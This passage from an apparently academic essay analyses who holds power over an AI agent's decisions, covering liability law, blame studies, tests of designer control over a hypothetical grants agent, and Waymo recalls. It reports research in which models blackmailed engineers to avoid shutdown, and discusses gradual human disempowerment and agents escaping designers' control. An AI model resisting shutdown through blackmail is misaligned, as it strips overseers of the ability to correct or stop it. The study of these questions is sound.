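Developers could also game the scale. Interface hopes that higher liability at level 5 would encourage them to build agents at level 3 or 4, with features such as approval for payments. That could be a real improvement, but a developer could get the same reduction in liability by adding an approval button that nobody has time to use properly. This would move liability to the caseworker without giving her any control. The brief's standard is whether users can reasonably exercise effective control, so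 a court applying it would have to consider both the agent's level and whether the caseworker has time to review what she approves.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A company that deploys an agent may cite the agent's autonomy as a defence. Air Canada tried something like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

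The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions is much less autonomous than the grants agent. But the tribunal considered whose website the chatbot was on and whether the airline had taken reasonable care that the answers were accurate, not how autonomous the chatbot was.

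California has since ruled out the defence by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault.

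If the woman who was refused a grant because she had no payslip lived in California and sued everyone involved, the city could argue that the vendor wrote the instruction on missing documents (leaving aside the special rules for suing a public body). The vendor could reply that the city had approved it. The model developer could argue that it could not have foreseen how a city would use its model. Under AB 316, none of them could defend themselves by blaming the agent, but the law doesn't determine which of them should pay.

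The argument about foreseeability could bring back part of the forbidden defence. A vendor might say that nobody could have predicted that the agent would distrust handwritten letters, which is close to saying that the agent acted on its own. But this claim is about the vendor's own knowledge, which a court could check. If the vendor had received 40 complaints about handwritten letters, the claim would fail however independently the agent had acted.

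The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 reaches a similar result by treating software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software that was still under their control, for example because they could have supplied an update. This rule is closer to a test of power than most, since it depends on what the maker could still change. But the directive mainly covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it would probably not help someone whose only loss was a grant.

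In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay defend the general approach of attributing an AI system's conduct to people or companies. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find legal intent, because intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. A company, for example, can be guilty of a crime even though it has no mind. If a business sets up software to make contracts, its decision to deploy the software supplies the intent for each contract, even if no employee sees that contract. The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, regularly binds employers to things they neither foresaw nor wanted.

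They also tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether the agents find negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They use the results to show how far an agent's behaviour can depart from its first instructions. From this they conclude that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and propose factors for deciding when. A court would apply these factors for a specific legal purpose, such as deciding whether a contract is binding. The finding wouldn't make the system a legal person, and a human or a company would still be responsible.

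This makes sense as legal policy, but it counts against using legal responsibility as evidence of control. If the law binds an employer to acts it couldn't foresee, being bound doesn't show that the employer controlled them. Gervais and Nay note that several American states would allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company deployed the grants agent, the company would be legally responsible, but there might be no person making its decisions.

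### How people assign blame

People readily treat an autonomous machine as responsible. In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021) gave participants stories in which a person and a robot failed at a task together. Participants divided the blame between the person, the robot and the circumstances. They blamed a robot without autonomy almost as little as the circumstances, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the person.

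The options for assigning blame didn't include the robot's designers. Participants who thought the designers had programmed the robot badly may have blamed the robot instead. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions of autonomy affect blame, but not that people would still blame the robot if they could blame its designers.

Carro and Lagnado's stories about bank hacking show a similar shift. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed both the user and the AI heavily. But when the AI itself chose to hack, they mostly answered as if blaming the user less meant blaming the AI more. In the other story, where the developer was careless, participants blamed the user less but the AI almost as much.

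People don't always blame the machine more when it has more control. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But if a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

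Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of automated cars, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead. The Tesla verdict fits their finding, since the jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as the company. But a single verdict can't confirm it, and a jury might have put most of the blame on a man searching for his phone at that speed whether or not the car was automated.

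Given these results, residents who hear that an "autonomous" agent refused their applications may blame the agent and, to a lesser extent, the caseworker. They may not consider the person who wrote the instruction on missing documents at all. A city official who wanted to avoid criticism would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the agent's autonomy.

### Liability as evidence of power

The main objection to learning about power from these rules is that lawmakers assign liability to compensate victims and deter harm, not to record who was in control. Under the British insurance rule, for example, a court can reduce the payment to an injured pedestrian who was partly at fault, but it needs another party's fault to compare with the pedestrian's. The *Automated vehicles* rules therefore treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The insurer wasn't controlling the car, but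 Parliament chose it because it can pay quickly.

Strict liability also doesn't show who had control. Interface gives the example of a dog owner who took every reasonable precaution and is still liable when the dog bites someone. The owner's liability doesn't show that the owner made the dog bite. Similarly, a rule that makes a vendor pay for everything its agent does can't show that the vendor controlled each decision. An agent that owns nothing and isn't a legal person couldn't pay damages, so the fact that no agent has ever had to pay them isn't evidence that agents have no power.

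The Tesla case shows how much the legal result can depend on who sues. Marquette Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee had been the injured party and sued Tesla, the same 67 to 33 split of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. Tesla would then have paid nothing instead of more than $240 million, even though its software and its power over the crash would have been the same.

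The objection is right that liability can't settle who holds power. But deterrence works only if the party that pays can do something about the harm. Fining an insurer for a car's bad lane changes would do little unless the insurer could put pressure on the maker, so the 2024 Act directs its orders to the authorised company. Lawmakers who choose a party for this reason are judging that it can affect what happens, and their judgement, though it may be wrong, is some evidence of power.

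It is better evidence about many cases than about one. The authorised company might halve the number of red lights its cars run without being able to predict or prevent any particular incident. Likewise, the vendor might test the grants agent more carefully and reduce its wrongful refusals from 20 a week to 10, but still not know which 10 families the agent would refuse. On Dahl's measure, the vendor has power over the applicants as a group, since its testing changes their chances. It is a separate question whether the agent has power over the choice between one family and another.

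Some legal rules also create power. A minister can take a type of car out of automated use by sending a notice because the law gives the minister the right to suspend its authorisation. Technical knowledge alone would not be enough. A city could do something similar by adding a contract clause that bars the vendor from changing the agent's instructions without permission. If the city enforced that clause, the vendor would lose some of its power over applicants, even if the agent's software and autonomy level stayed the same.

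The laws and cases therefore support only the conclusion that when a user loses control, it often divides among several parties, and a machine may take over one part of the job while people keep or gain others. Someone judging the grant case can trace each part by asking who could give it to the caseworker. The city could restore her time to object by hiring nine more people, and the vendor could give her a say over missing documents, which she never had, by changing an instruction. If neither the city nor the vendor could change how the agent decides which handwritten letters to believe, even after trying, that would be a much stronger reason than the caseworker's loss of control to attribute this power to the agent.

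## Testing what control the designers keep

The grants agent's independence from its two designers, the model developer and the vendor, is separate from its independence from the caseworker. AI researchers were writing about independence from designers in the 1990s, long before anyone graded AI agents by the user's role.

### Autonomy from the designer

Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. They use insects as examples of low autonomy, with evolution as the designer. If someone takes away the ball of dung that a dung beetle is carrying to plug its nest, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt will appear has more autonomy, because it no longer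 depends on its designer's guesses about the house.

This definition is about knowledge, and a designer can lose the advantage in knowledge without losing control. The vacuum cleaner may have collected far more information about the house than its designer has, but it still cleans because the designer made clean floors its measure of success.

Language models raise another difficulty. Chai and Railton (2025) explain in *Agency in Humans and AI* that developers make these models by applying general learning methods to huge amounts of data, not by writing explicit rules. Suppose the grants agent distrusts handwritten letters because of some pattern in that data. The distrust was there from the start, so the agent didn't learn it from applicants, but neither designer knew about it. Russell and Norvig's definition therefore doesn't clearly count it as either the designer's knowledge or something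 the agent learned for itself.

*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from a particular party with regard to a particular resource or goal, and otherwise depends on that party. The grants agent is autonomous from the caseworker in choosing which records to open, but depends on the city for the money it pays out. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) had already distinguished executive autonomy, roughly deciding how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, roughly having goals of one's own. An agent could have a lot of executive autonomy without any motivational autonomy.

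For the grants agent, a useful claim would be that it is autonomous from the vendor in judging handwritten letters, a claim specific enough for a rater to test.

### Four questions about the designers

Four questions cover the control designers might have. The rater asks each question about one designer and one kind of response at a time.

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
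| Did they set the aims and limits? | Training objectives, instructions and permissions, with their authors and dates | A published statement of values |
| Can they predict the conduct? | Predictions about new cases, written down before the agent runs | An explanation after the event |
| Can they change it after release? | Results before and after a real change | A right to make changes |
| Can they stop it? | A rehearsal in which they turned it off | An off switch that nobody has tried |

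Designers can set an aim and still get conduct they didn't want. In Russell and Norvig's example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects could clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Designers can also set an aim so general that a rater who knows it can predict little about what the system will do. In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) observe that a robot learning by trial and error works out how to do a task, while people still decide what the task is. But they also describe robots whose programmers give them only an aim like curiosity, and which then choose their own tasks.

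**Prediction.** The vendor could predict which of the week's 50 landlord's letters the agent will believe. The agent believes 30 of them, so someone who guessed "believed" every time would be right 60 percent of the time, and the vendor has to do better than that. If $h$ is the share of predictions that are right and $g$ is the share that guessing would get right, a simple score is

$$S = \frac{h-g}{1-g}$$

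With 46 correct predictions out of 50, the vendor scores (0.92 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.80. With 31, it scores 0.05, which is hardly better than guessing.

The vendor could correctly predict that the agent will believe about 30 letters and still fail this test because it doesn't know which 30. Similarly, the programmer of a chess computer can expect it to win without knowing its moves.

**Change.** Suppose 20 of the 50 letters are handwritten and the vendor tells the agent to trust them as much as printed ones.

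| | Believed before | Believed after | Dahl's M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters (20) | 8 | 14 | +0.30 |
| Printed letters (30) | 22 | 16 | −0.20 |

By Dahl's measure, the vendor has power over both groups. But it wanted only the first result, so it has only partly succeeded by Weber's test of carrying out one's own will. A rater who looked only at handwritten letters would miss this.

Designers also need to find out when something has gone wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, list four possibilities for checking a delegated task: the agent checks its own work, a third party does, the client does, or nobody does. In the grant case, the city could easily assume that the vendor checks the letters while the vendor assumes that the city does. The vendor could correct the agent in an afternoon, but it wouldn't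 know that anything needed correcting.

**Stopping.** In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates the power to withdraw an agent's authority from the power to shut it down, since different parties may hold them. If the city withdraws the agent's authority on Friday but the vendor's computers keep running it until Monday, the agent keeps sending refusal letters all weekend with no right to decide anything. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, even if its goals came from someone else. This criterion settles who is entitled to stop the agent, but a rater also has to check that stopping it works.

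### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The model developer's answers to the last two questions depend heavily on how it distributes the model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), and anyone with a copy can run the model.

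| Question | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the aims and limits? | The developer in training, then the agent builder and deployer | The same parties, plus anyone who retrains a copy |
| Can the developer predict the conduct? | It can test the version that customers use | It can test the original, but not copies that others have altered |
| Who can change the model? | The developer | Whoever has the copy |
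| Who can stop it? | The developer, by ending the service | Whoever runs the copy |

Suppose the vendor replaces a hosted model with a downloadable one that makes the same decisions. The caseworker's screen and her "reverse" button don't change, so the agent's autonomy level stays the same. But the model developer can no longer change or stop the model that decides the grants. The developer's licence might still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have formal authority and very little real authority until it discovered a violation and went to court.

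The control the developer loses passes to the vendor, or to the city if the city runs the copy, so the agent gains none. A rater who checked only the developer would wrongly think the agent had escaped human control. The developer's earlier choices still matter, because any disposition it trained into the model stays in every copy until someone trains it out.

Hosting the model gives the developer power that the city may not notice. Suppose 200 cities each use an agent built on the same hosted model to decide 1,000 applications a week, and a new version of the model lowers every applicant's chance of a grant by one percentage point. No applicant could detect the change, and each city would see only ten fewer grants a week. Across all 200 cities, 2,000 fewer families a week would get a grant. Lazar makes the general point that a party may have very little power over any one person and a great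 deal over all of them together.

### How well training fixes conduct

Designers could formally have all four kinds of control and still be bad at shaping what a model does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's post about the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time and that no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

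Anthropic didn't intend its model to blackmail anyone. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news report on the research, explains that the behaviour came from the model's initial training on large amounts of data. Later training consisted of ordinary chat and didn't cover agents using tools, so it didn't remove the behaviour. For blackmail, then, the answer to the first question was no. The answer to the third was yes, though the obvious method didn't work well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

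Other training methods carried over better to the test. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal. This cut the model's own misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though the model faced no such dilemmas itself in this training. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

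With the direct method, a designer can be wrong about its own control. If the vendor trained the grants agent on 100 handwritten letters and then tested it on similar ones, the vendor might conclude that it had fixed the problem even though the agent still distrusted letters in other formats. The rater should therefore ask for results on cases unlike those used in training.

If a fault shows up in none of $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). With no faults in 300 test applications, the rate could be 1 percent, or ten faults a week if the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week. The true rate could be much higher if the test applications don't resemble the real ones.

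The success against blackmail also concerns a disposition Anthropic had already found. Designers may be able to fix a disposition thoroughly once they find it, but have much less control over those they haven't looked for.

A developer that can't make a model behave as intended can still decide not to release it. This veto is crude because it blocks the model's good behavior along with the bad. It also applies only before release, so it isn't evidence that the developer could withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already relied on.

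### The case for the designers

One side argues that when designers train a disposition into an agent and can revise it, the power is theirs and the agent is their means of exercising it. This follows from Lazar's test of effective control, which doesn't require designers to foresee every decision.

Suppose the vendor trains the agent with a penalty $b$ for refusing someone who qualifies and a penalty $c$ for paying someone who doesn't. If the agent estimates that an applicant qualifies with probability $p$, refusing has an expected penalty of $pb$ and granting has one of $(1-p)c$. An agent that minimises the penalty grants the application when

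$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With equal penalties for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, the agent must be more than 50 percent sure that an applicant qualifies before it pays. If the vendor makes the penalty for a wrongful payment four times that for a wrongful refusal, the agent must be more than 80 percent sure. Of the 50 applicants with landlord's letters, perhaps 30 pass the first threshold and only 12 pass the second, so 18 people lose a grant. The vendor caused these refusals by choosing the penalties, even though it may not know how the agent arrives at $p$ and no line of code refuses any of the 18. *Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about platforms that choose what their recommendation systems maximise, and calls this a political choice within the mathematics of training.

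Designers may also keep some influence over an agent that generates its own goals. In *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno define autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals from motivations. By that definition nobody can control an agent's autonomy from outside, but designers can choose motivations that guide what it does. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) add that designers can in principle control how an agent pursues goals, because they decide how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses tools. A vendor could use those settings to make the grants agent less persistent, but the settings wouldn't let the vendor choose which letters the agent believes.

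*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) extends this argument. Human officials tend to develop real authority that differs from what the organisation chart gives them. The paper holds that an AI agent has no such tendency, so the gap between formal and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. This conclusion is often right, as the instruction on missing documents shows, but the premise is too strong. A model that resorts to blackmail to avoid shutdown also creates a gap between its formal authority and what it does, whatever the reason.

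A company's claim that its product acts on its own also warrants suspicion. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to a model in a social setting, not a property inside it, and that this attribution can shift blame away from developers. But a vendor that wants to avoid blame might also be unable to change how its agent judges letters, and only a test of its control would show whether that is true.

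### The case for the agent

The opposing argument is that designers neither choose nor foresee much of what a learning system does. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that if a machine learns its own rules from experience, its maker can't predict what it will do and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. His subject was responsibility, but the premise about prediction also matters for power. Luck and d'Inverno's own example supports the opposing argument. In it, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is one goal it might produce. A designer who made an agent greedy would have influenced what it did without choosing the robbery.

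Unpredictability alone doesn't make an agent autonomous, though. The roboticist Tim Smithers, whom Timaite and Castelle discuss, defined autonomy as self-steering behaviour that an observer can't predict because it keeps evolving. If unpredictability were the only requirement, a pair of dice would be autonomous. Designers may also be able to change or stop an agent even when they can't predict what it will do.

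Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that go on learning while people use them. The grants agent doesn't learn from its applicants, so the vendor can test how the same model treats as many invented letters as it likes. If the vendor doesn't run those tests, it is choosing not to know. The gap would be harder to close if the agent adjusted itself after each application, because the system would have changed since last month's tests.

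Dependence on AI is another reason to doubt that the designers keep control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over economies and states without any AI seizing power. AI would take over more of the work that these institutions now need people for, and anyone who held back would fall behind competitors. An off switch could still work in such a world, but using it might do more damage than anyone was willing to accept.

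Whether anyone will use the grants agent's off switch depends on whether the city has staff to take over. Suppose that stopping the agent for a week delays 1,000 decisions and that each delay does $200 of harm, for a total of $200,000. The agent wrongly refuses 20 applications in a normal week, and at $3,000 each these refusals do $60,000 of harm. Stopping the agent would therefore do more harm than letting it run, unless there were at least 67 wrongful refusals that week. But if the city had nine trained people on call who, together with the caseworker, could read every file, stopping would cost only their wages of $13,500. It would then be worthwhile if there were at least five wrongful refusals, assuming that the staff made no such mistakes themselves.

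This doesn't yet mean that the agent has gained the city's power. If the city can't manage without the agent and the vendor can turn it off, the vendor gains power because it can demand a higher price. Dependence also makes it harder to stop the agent than to change it, and a vendor that can correct the agent while it runs doesn't need to turn it off. The evidence that the agent has gained power is therefore much stronger when attempts to change it have also failed.

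### Effects that nobody chose

Some effects may not be anyone's exercise of power. Suppose the agents in all 200 cities slightly prefer printed letters, and landlords gradually notice and start to print theirs. Tenants whose landlords don't own a printer then lose grants more often. The model developer didn't plan this, and neither did the vendors, the cities or the landlords. Each agent changes the outcome of its own cases, but no single agent caused the shift to printed letters that made the disadvantage much worse.

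Lazar would describe this as the effect of a social structure, a pattern of roles, incentives and habits that makes certain outcomes more likely for certain people. He accepts that such effects can look just like the effects of power, but prefers to reserve the word "power" for relations between agents. Chiappetta and Mahari make the related argument that when a chain of automated actions causes harm nobody specified, responsibility dissipates among developers, deployers and users rather than passing to the system, and there may be nobody left to hold responsible.

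Chance can produce a similar result. The city could check for this by running the same 50 applications through the agent ten times. If 12 applicants got a grant on some runs and a refusal on others, their outcomes would depend partly on chance. The agent would decide those outcomes only as a coin toss does, because it would have no consistent way of treating the 12 applicants. The power would belong to whoever could replace chance with a consistent rule, if anyone could.

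This third answer is right for some cases, but it often stops being right once somebody investigates. Before anyone knew about the preference for printed letters, perhaps nobody was exercising power through it. If the developer then finds the preference, could remove it with a week's work and decides not to, the developer is exercising power by leaving it in place, even though the software hasn't changed. The same is true of a developer that learns from its own tests that a model is disposed to blackmail and releases it unchanged.

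### Findings that would count as a shift

Before concluding that the agent has power over a response, a rater needs to establish that the response changes what happens to someone and that the agent gives it consistently. The rater can then consider the answers to the four questions together.

| Set it | Can predict it | Can change it | Can stop it | Who has power over the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
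| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The designers, with the agent as their means |
| Yes | Yes | No, but the holder of a copy can | No, but the holder of a copy can | The holder; the designers exercised theirs before release |
| No | Not until tests reveal it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps nobody at first; the designers once they know and leave it |
| No | Only in outline | No, after serious attempts | Yes, at a bearable cost | The agent over the response, the designers over whether it runs |
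| No | Only in outline | No, after serious attempts | Only at a cost nobody will pay | The agent, if no other party can do better |

The last two rows require real attempts to change the agent. A vendor that says it can't change how the agent judges letters should be able to show what it tried, such as new instructions, retraining or a different model, and what happened each time. Replacing the model counts as changing the agent, so a vendor with ten other models would find it hard to qualify. The rater also has to ask the deployer and anyone else with access, because one of them may have power that the designers lack.

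The blackmail case fits the third row because Anthropic could remove the behaviour once it knew about it. If every kind of training had failed, it would have been closer to the last two rows.

None of these findings corresponds to a level on the scales now used for agents. *From Tool to Agent* points out that work on agent autonomy mostly concerns the agent and its immediate user, and Pianca and Santucci found that schemes that otherwise differed all included independence from humans. An agent that never consults its user could belong in any row of the table. So could one that asks permission for everything, if the designers couldn't change what it chose to ask about or how it described the options.

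Chiappetta and Mahari's own scale isn't about the user, but it has the same limitation. They score an agent from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. The average determines which of five levels the agent is assigned. A hypothetical system for drafting contracts averages about 3.0, the second-highest level. It would get the same score whether its developer could correct it overnight or had published the weights and lost track of every copy.

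An older scheme comes closer. According to Pianca and Santucci, Zeigler proposed three levels in 1990: a system that achieves objectives people have set, one that also adapts to major changes in its surroundings, and one that develops its own objectives. The third level concerns independence from designers because it depends on who sets the objectives. But it covers only the first of the four questions. A maker could still retrain an agent every month even if the agent chose all its own objectives.

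## Applying the steps to cases

The city could run its grants agent under four arrangements, which differ in what the caseworker does:

- Advice only: the agent suggests a grant or a refusal, and a caseworker makes the decision. The city employs ten caseworkers, enough to read all 1,000 files at 24 minutes each.
- Approval: nothing goes out until the caseworker approves it. She works alone, so she reads 100 files and clicks through the other 900. She reverses 20 of the recommendations she reads, or 2 percent of the week's total.
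- Exceptions only: the agent sends her the 100 files it is least sure about and decides the other 900. She can look those up afterwards, but nobody shows them to her.
- Stop only: nobody reviews decisions or hears about them, but the city can suspend the agent.

In all four, the agent runs on a hosted model, and the vendor controls its settings and can test them on old files.

### The vendor changes a setting

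Suppose that under the approval arrangement, the vendor changes a setting so that the agent recommends refusal in 40 percent of cases instead of 30. The caseworker still reverses 2 percent of recommendations of each kind. The share of applications that end in refusal was

$$0.30 \times 0.98 + 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.308$$

and is now

$$0.40 \times 0.98 + 0.60 \times 0.02 = 0.404$$

Refusals rise from 308 to 404 per 1,000. The vendor's choice raises the average applicant's chance of refusal by 9.6 percentage points, which gives it an M of 0.096 on Dahl's measure. The agent is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels before and after the change.

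The change affects only the 100 applicants whose recommendation switches from grant to refusal. Their chance of refusal rises from 2 to 98 percent, so the vendor's M is 0.96 over each of them and 0 over everyone else. The caseworker changes 20 decisions under either setting, and many of her changes hurt the applicant. Under the old setting, she turned six refusals into grants and 14 grants into refusals. Her share of the outcome on the entropy measure falls only slightly, from 16 to about 15 percent.

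The calculation assumes that she reverses the new refusals no more often than the old ones. But she would read about ten of the 100 switched files, and she might notice that these applicants qualify. Even if she reversed all ten refusals, the other 90 would still go out.

The same setting has a different effect under the other arrangements. With advice only, the ten caseworkers decide from the evidence, though the agent's suggestion might sway them in, say, ten of the 100 switched files. With exceptions only, many of the switched files are likely to reach the caseworker, because the agent is often least sure about applicants near the line between grant and refusal. If she reads 60 of the 100 and decides them as she would have before, the other 40 are extra refusals. With stop only, all 100 extra refusals go out.

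| Arrangement | Nominal level | Level in use | Caseworker's real authority | Designer control | Who has power over refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 4 | 4 | High: ten caseworkers decide every file, using the records the agent opened | The vendor's setting adds 10 refusals | The city, through its caseworkers |
| Approval | 5 | 5 for 100 files, about 7 for 900 | Low: she changes 20 decisions | The setting adds 96 | Mostly the vendor |
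| Exceptions only | 5 for 100 files, 8 for 900 | The same, if she reads every exception | High for 100 files, none for 900 | The setting adds 40, and the vendor can change what counts as an exception | The caseworker over the exceptions, the vendor over the rest |
| Stop only | 10 | 10 | None | The setting adds 100 | The vendor over the refusal rate, the city over whether the agent runs |

The vendor has less power when the caseworker reviews only exceptions than when the caseworker must approve the agent's decisions, even though most decisions are then made at a higher autonomy level. The caseworker may also have more power. Someone who reads the 100 most doubtful files could easily find 35 decisions to change, compared with 20 in a random 100. This advantage depends on the agent flagging the decisions that are most likely to need changing. It would also disappear if the vendor changed the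 settings so that the agent flagged almost nothing.

Even the advice-only verdict has a gap, because the caseworkers wouldn't see the 50 letters in the database that the agent didn't open. To close that gap, the city would have to let caseworkers search the records themselves or have the vendor tell the agent to open that database.

If the city can only stop the agent, it can end every refusal by suspending it, though on the earlier figures that would usually do more harm than good. The vendor can set the refusal rate in an afternoon, test what the change will do and reverse it, so the table doesn't give the agent power over refusals even at level 10.

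### Downloaded weights and an unplanned pattern

If the agent ran on downloaded weights that the model developer couldn't alter, the verdicts about the refusal rate would stay the same, because the setting belongs to the vendor either way. Only the verdict about faults from the model's training would change, because the power to correct them would pass from the developer to the vendor.

Now suppose an audit finds a pattern of refusals that nobody specified. The auditors take the 60 applicants from one week who have moved home at least three times in two years. They run each file through the agent twice, once with the true address history and once with a single address. The agent recommends refusing 36 of the applicants with the true history and 18 with the single address. It does the same when the auditors repeat the test, and no instruction mentions addresses.

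Frequent moves therefore raise these applicants' chance of a recommended refusal by 0.30, which adds 18 recommended refusals a week. With advice only, the caseworkers can overrule all 18. With approval, about 17 of the 18 go out if caseworkers reverse recommendations at the usual rate. With stop only, all 18 go out. With exceptions only, the caseworker never sees these files if the agent is confident about them, so the arrangement offers no protection.

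Who had this power before the audit depends on the account of power used. If Dahl's measure is extended to machines, the agent had it. On Lukes's account, the vendor could have had it, because he counts inaction and unintended effects, and the vendor could have run the same test. By Weber's definition, nobody had it, since nobody was carrying out their will. Lazar's test is harder to apply, because the pattern came from learning, which is a reason to say the agent had the power, but a vendor that could have found and removed the pattern had at least the means of effective control.

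Much of this disagreement ends if the vendor reads the audit and leaves in place a pattern that a new instruction would remove. The vendor then holds the power, and even Weber's definition fits if the city objects and the vendor refuses to act.

Combining the two changes gives the strongest case that the agent has power. The model developer can't reach the copy, and the vendor tries new instructions, retraining and several other models, but the pattern persists every time. If the city can only stop the agent, Lazar's test would support the conclusion that the agent has power over how it treats frequent movers, while the city has power over whether it runs. Lukes would probably still disagree, because nobody can reasonably hold software responsible. If the agent only gives advice, the caseworkers can still ignore it, and the city keeps the power on any of these views. The autonomy level matters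 most when the designers' control has failed, because the people who decide the files are then the applicants' remaining protection.

### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Passengers have very little control over the driving. They can tap "Pull over" to end a ride early, and the car then finds a safe spot to stop (Waymo, *In-car features*). Waymo also asks riders not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The company classes its system as SAE level 4, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

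The company has much more control, as its handling of a school bus fault shows. Drivers in Texas must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, which did not lead them to break this rule until a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

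Waymo described this fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, a company committee ordered a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Another committee did not decide on a formal recall until 2 December. Waymo owned all the cars, so no other owner had to agree to the fix, and no car had to go to a garage.

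This chronology comes from Waymo, which credits its own monitoring. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, so outside pressure may have hastened the fix. NHTSA (2025) found that, in the incident behind the investigation, a car with no safety operator had driven around a bus near students who were getting off. People affected by the cars had less influence. The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, which suggests that the choice was Waymo's.

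The violations continued after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The later incidents may have had other causes, so they don't prove the fix failed.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars that Waymo wasn't operating also passed the bus. The NTSB is still investigating, but the sequence suggests that the worker's answer led the car to proceed. If so, a person made the most important decision for a car at level 4.

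Waymo insists that its remote assistance workers give advice but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car. About 70 workers are on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Every company in an inquiry by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office doubted this after the Austin incident.

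Waymo has had more trouble correcting how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into active construction lanes, and the company imposed restrictions again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

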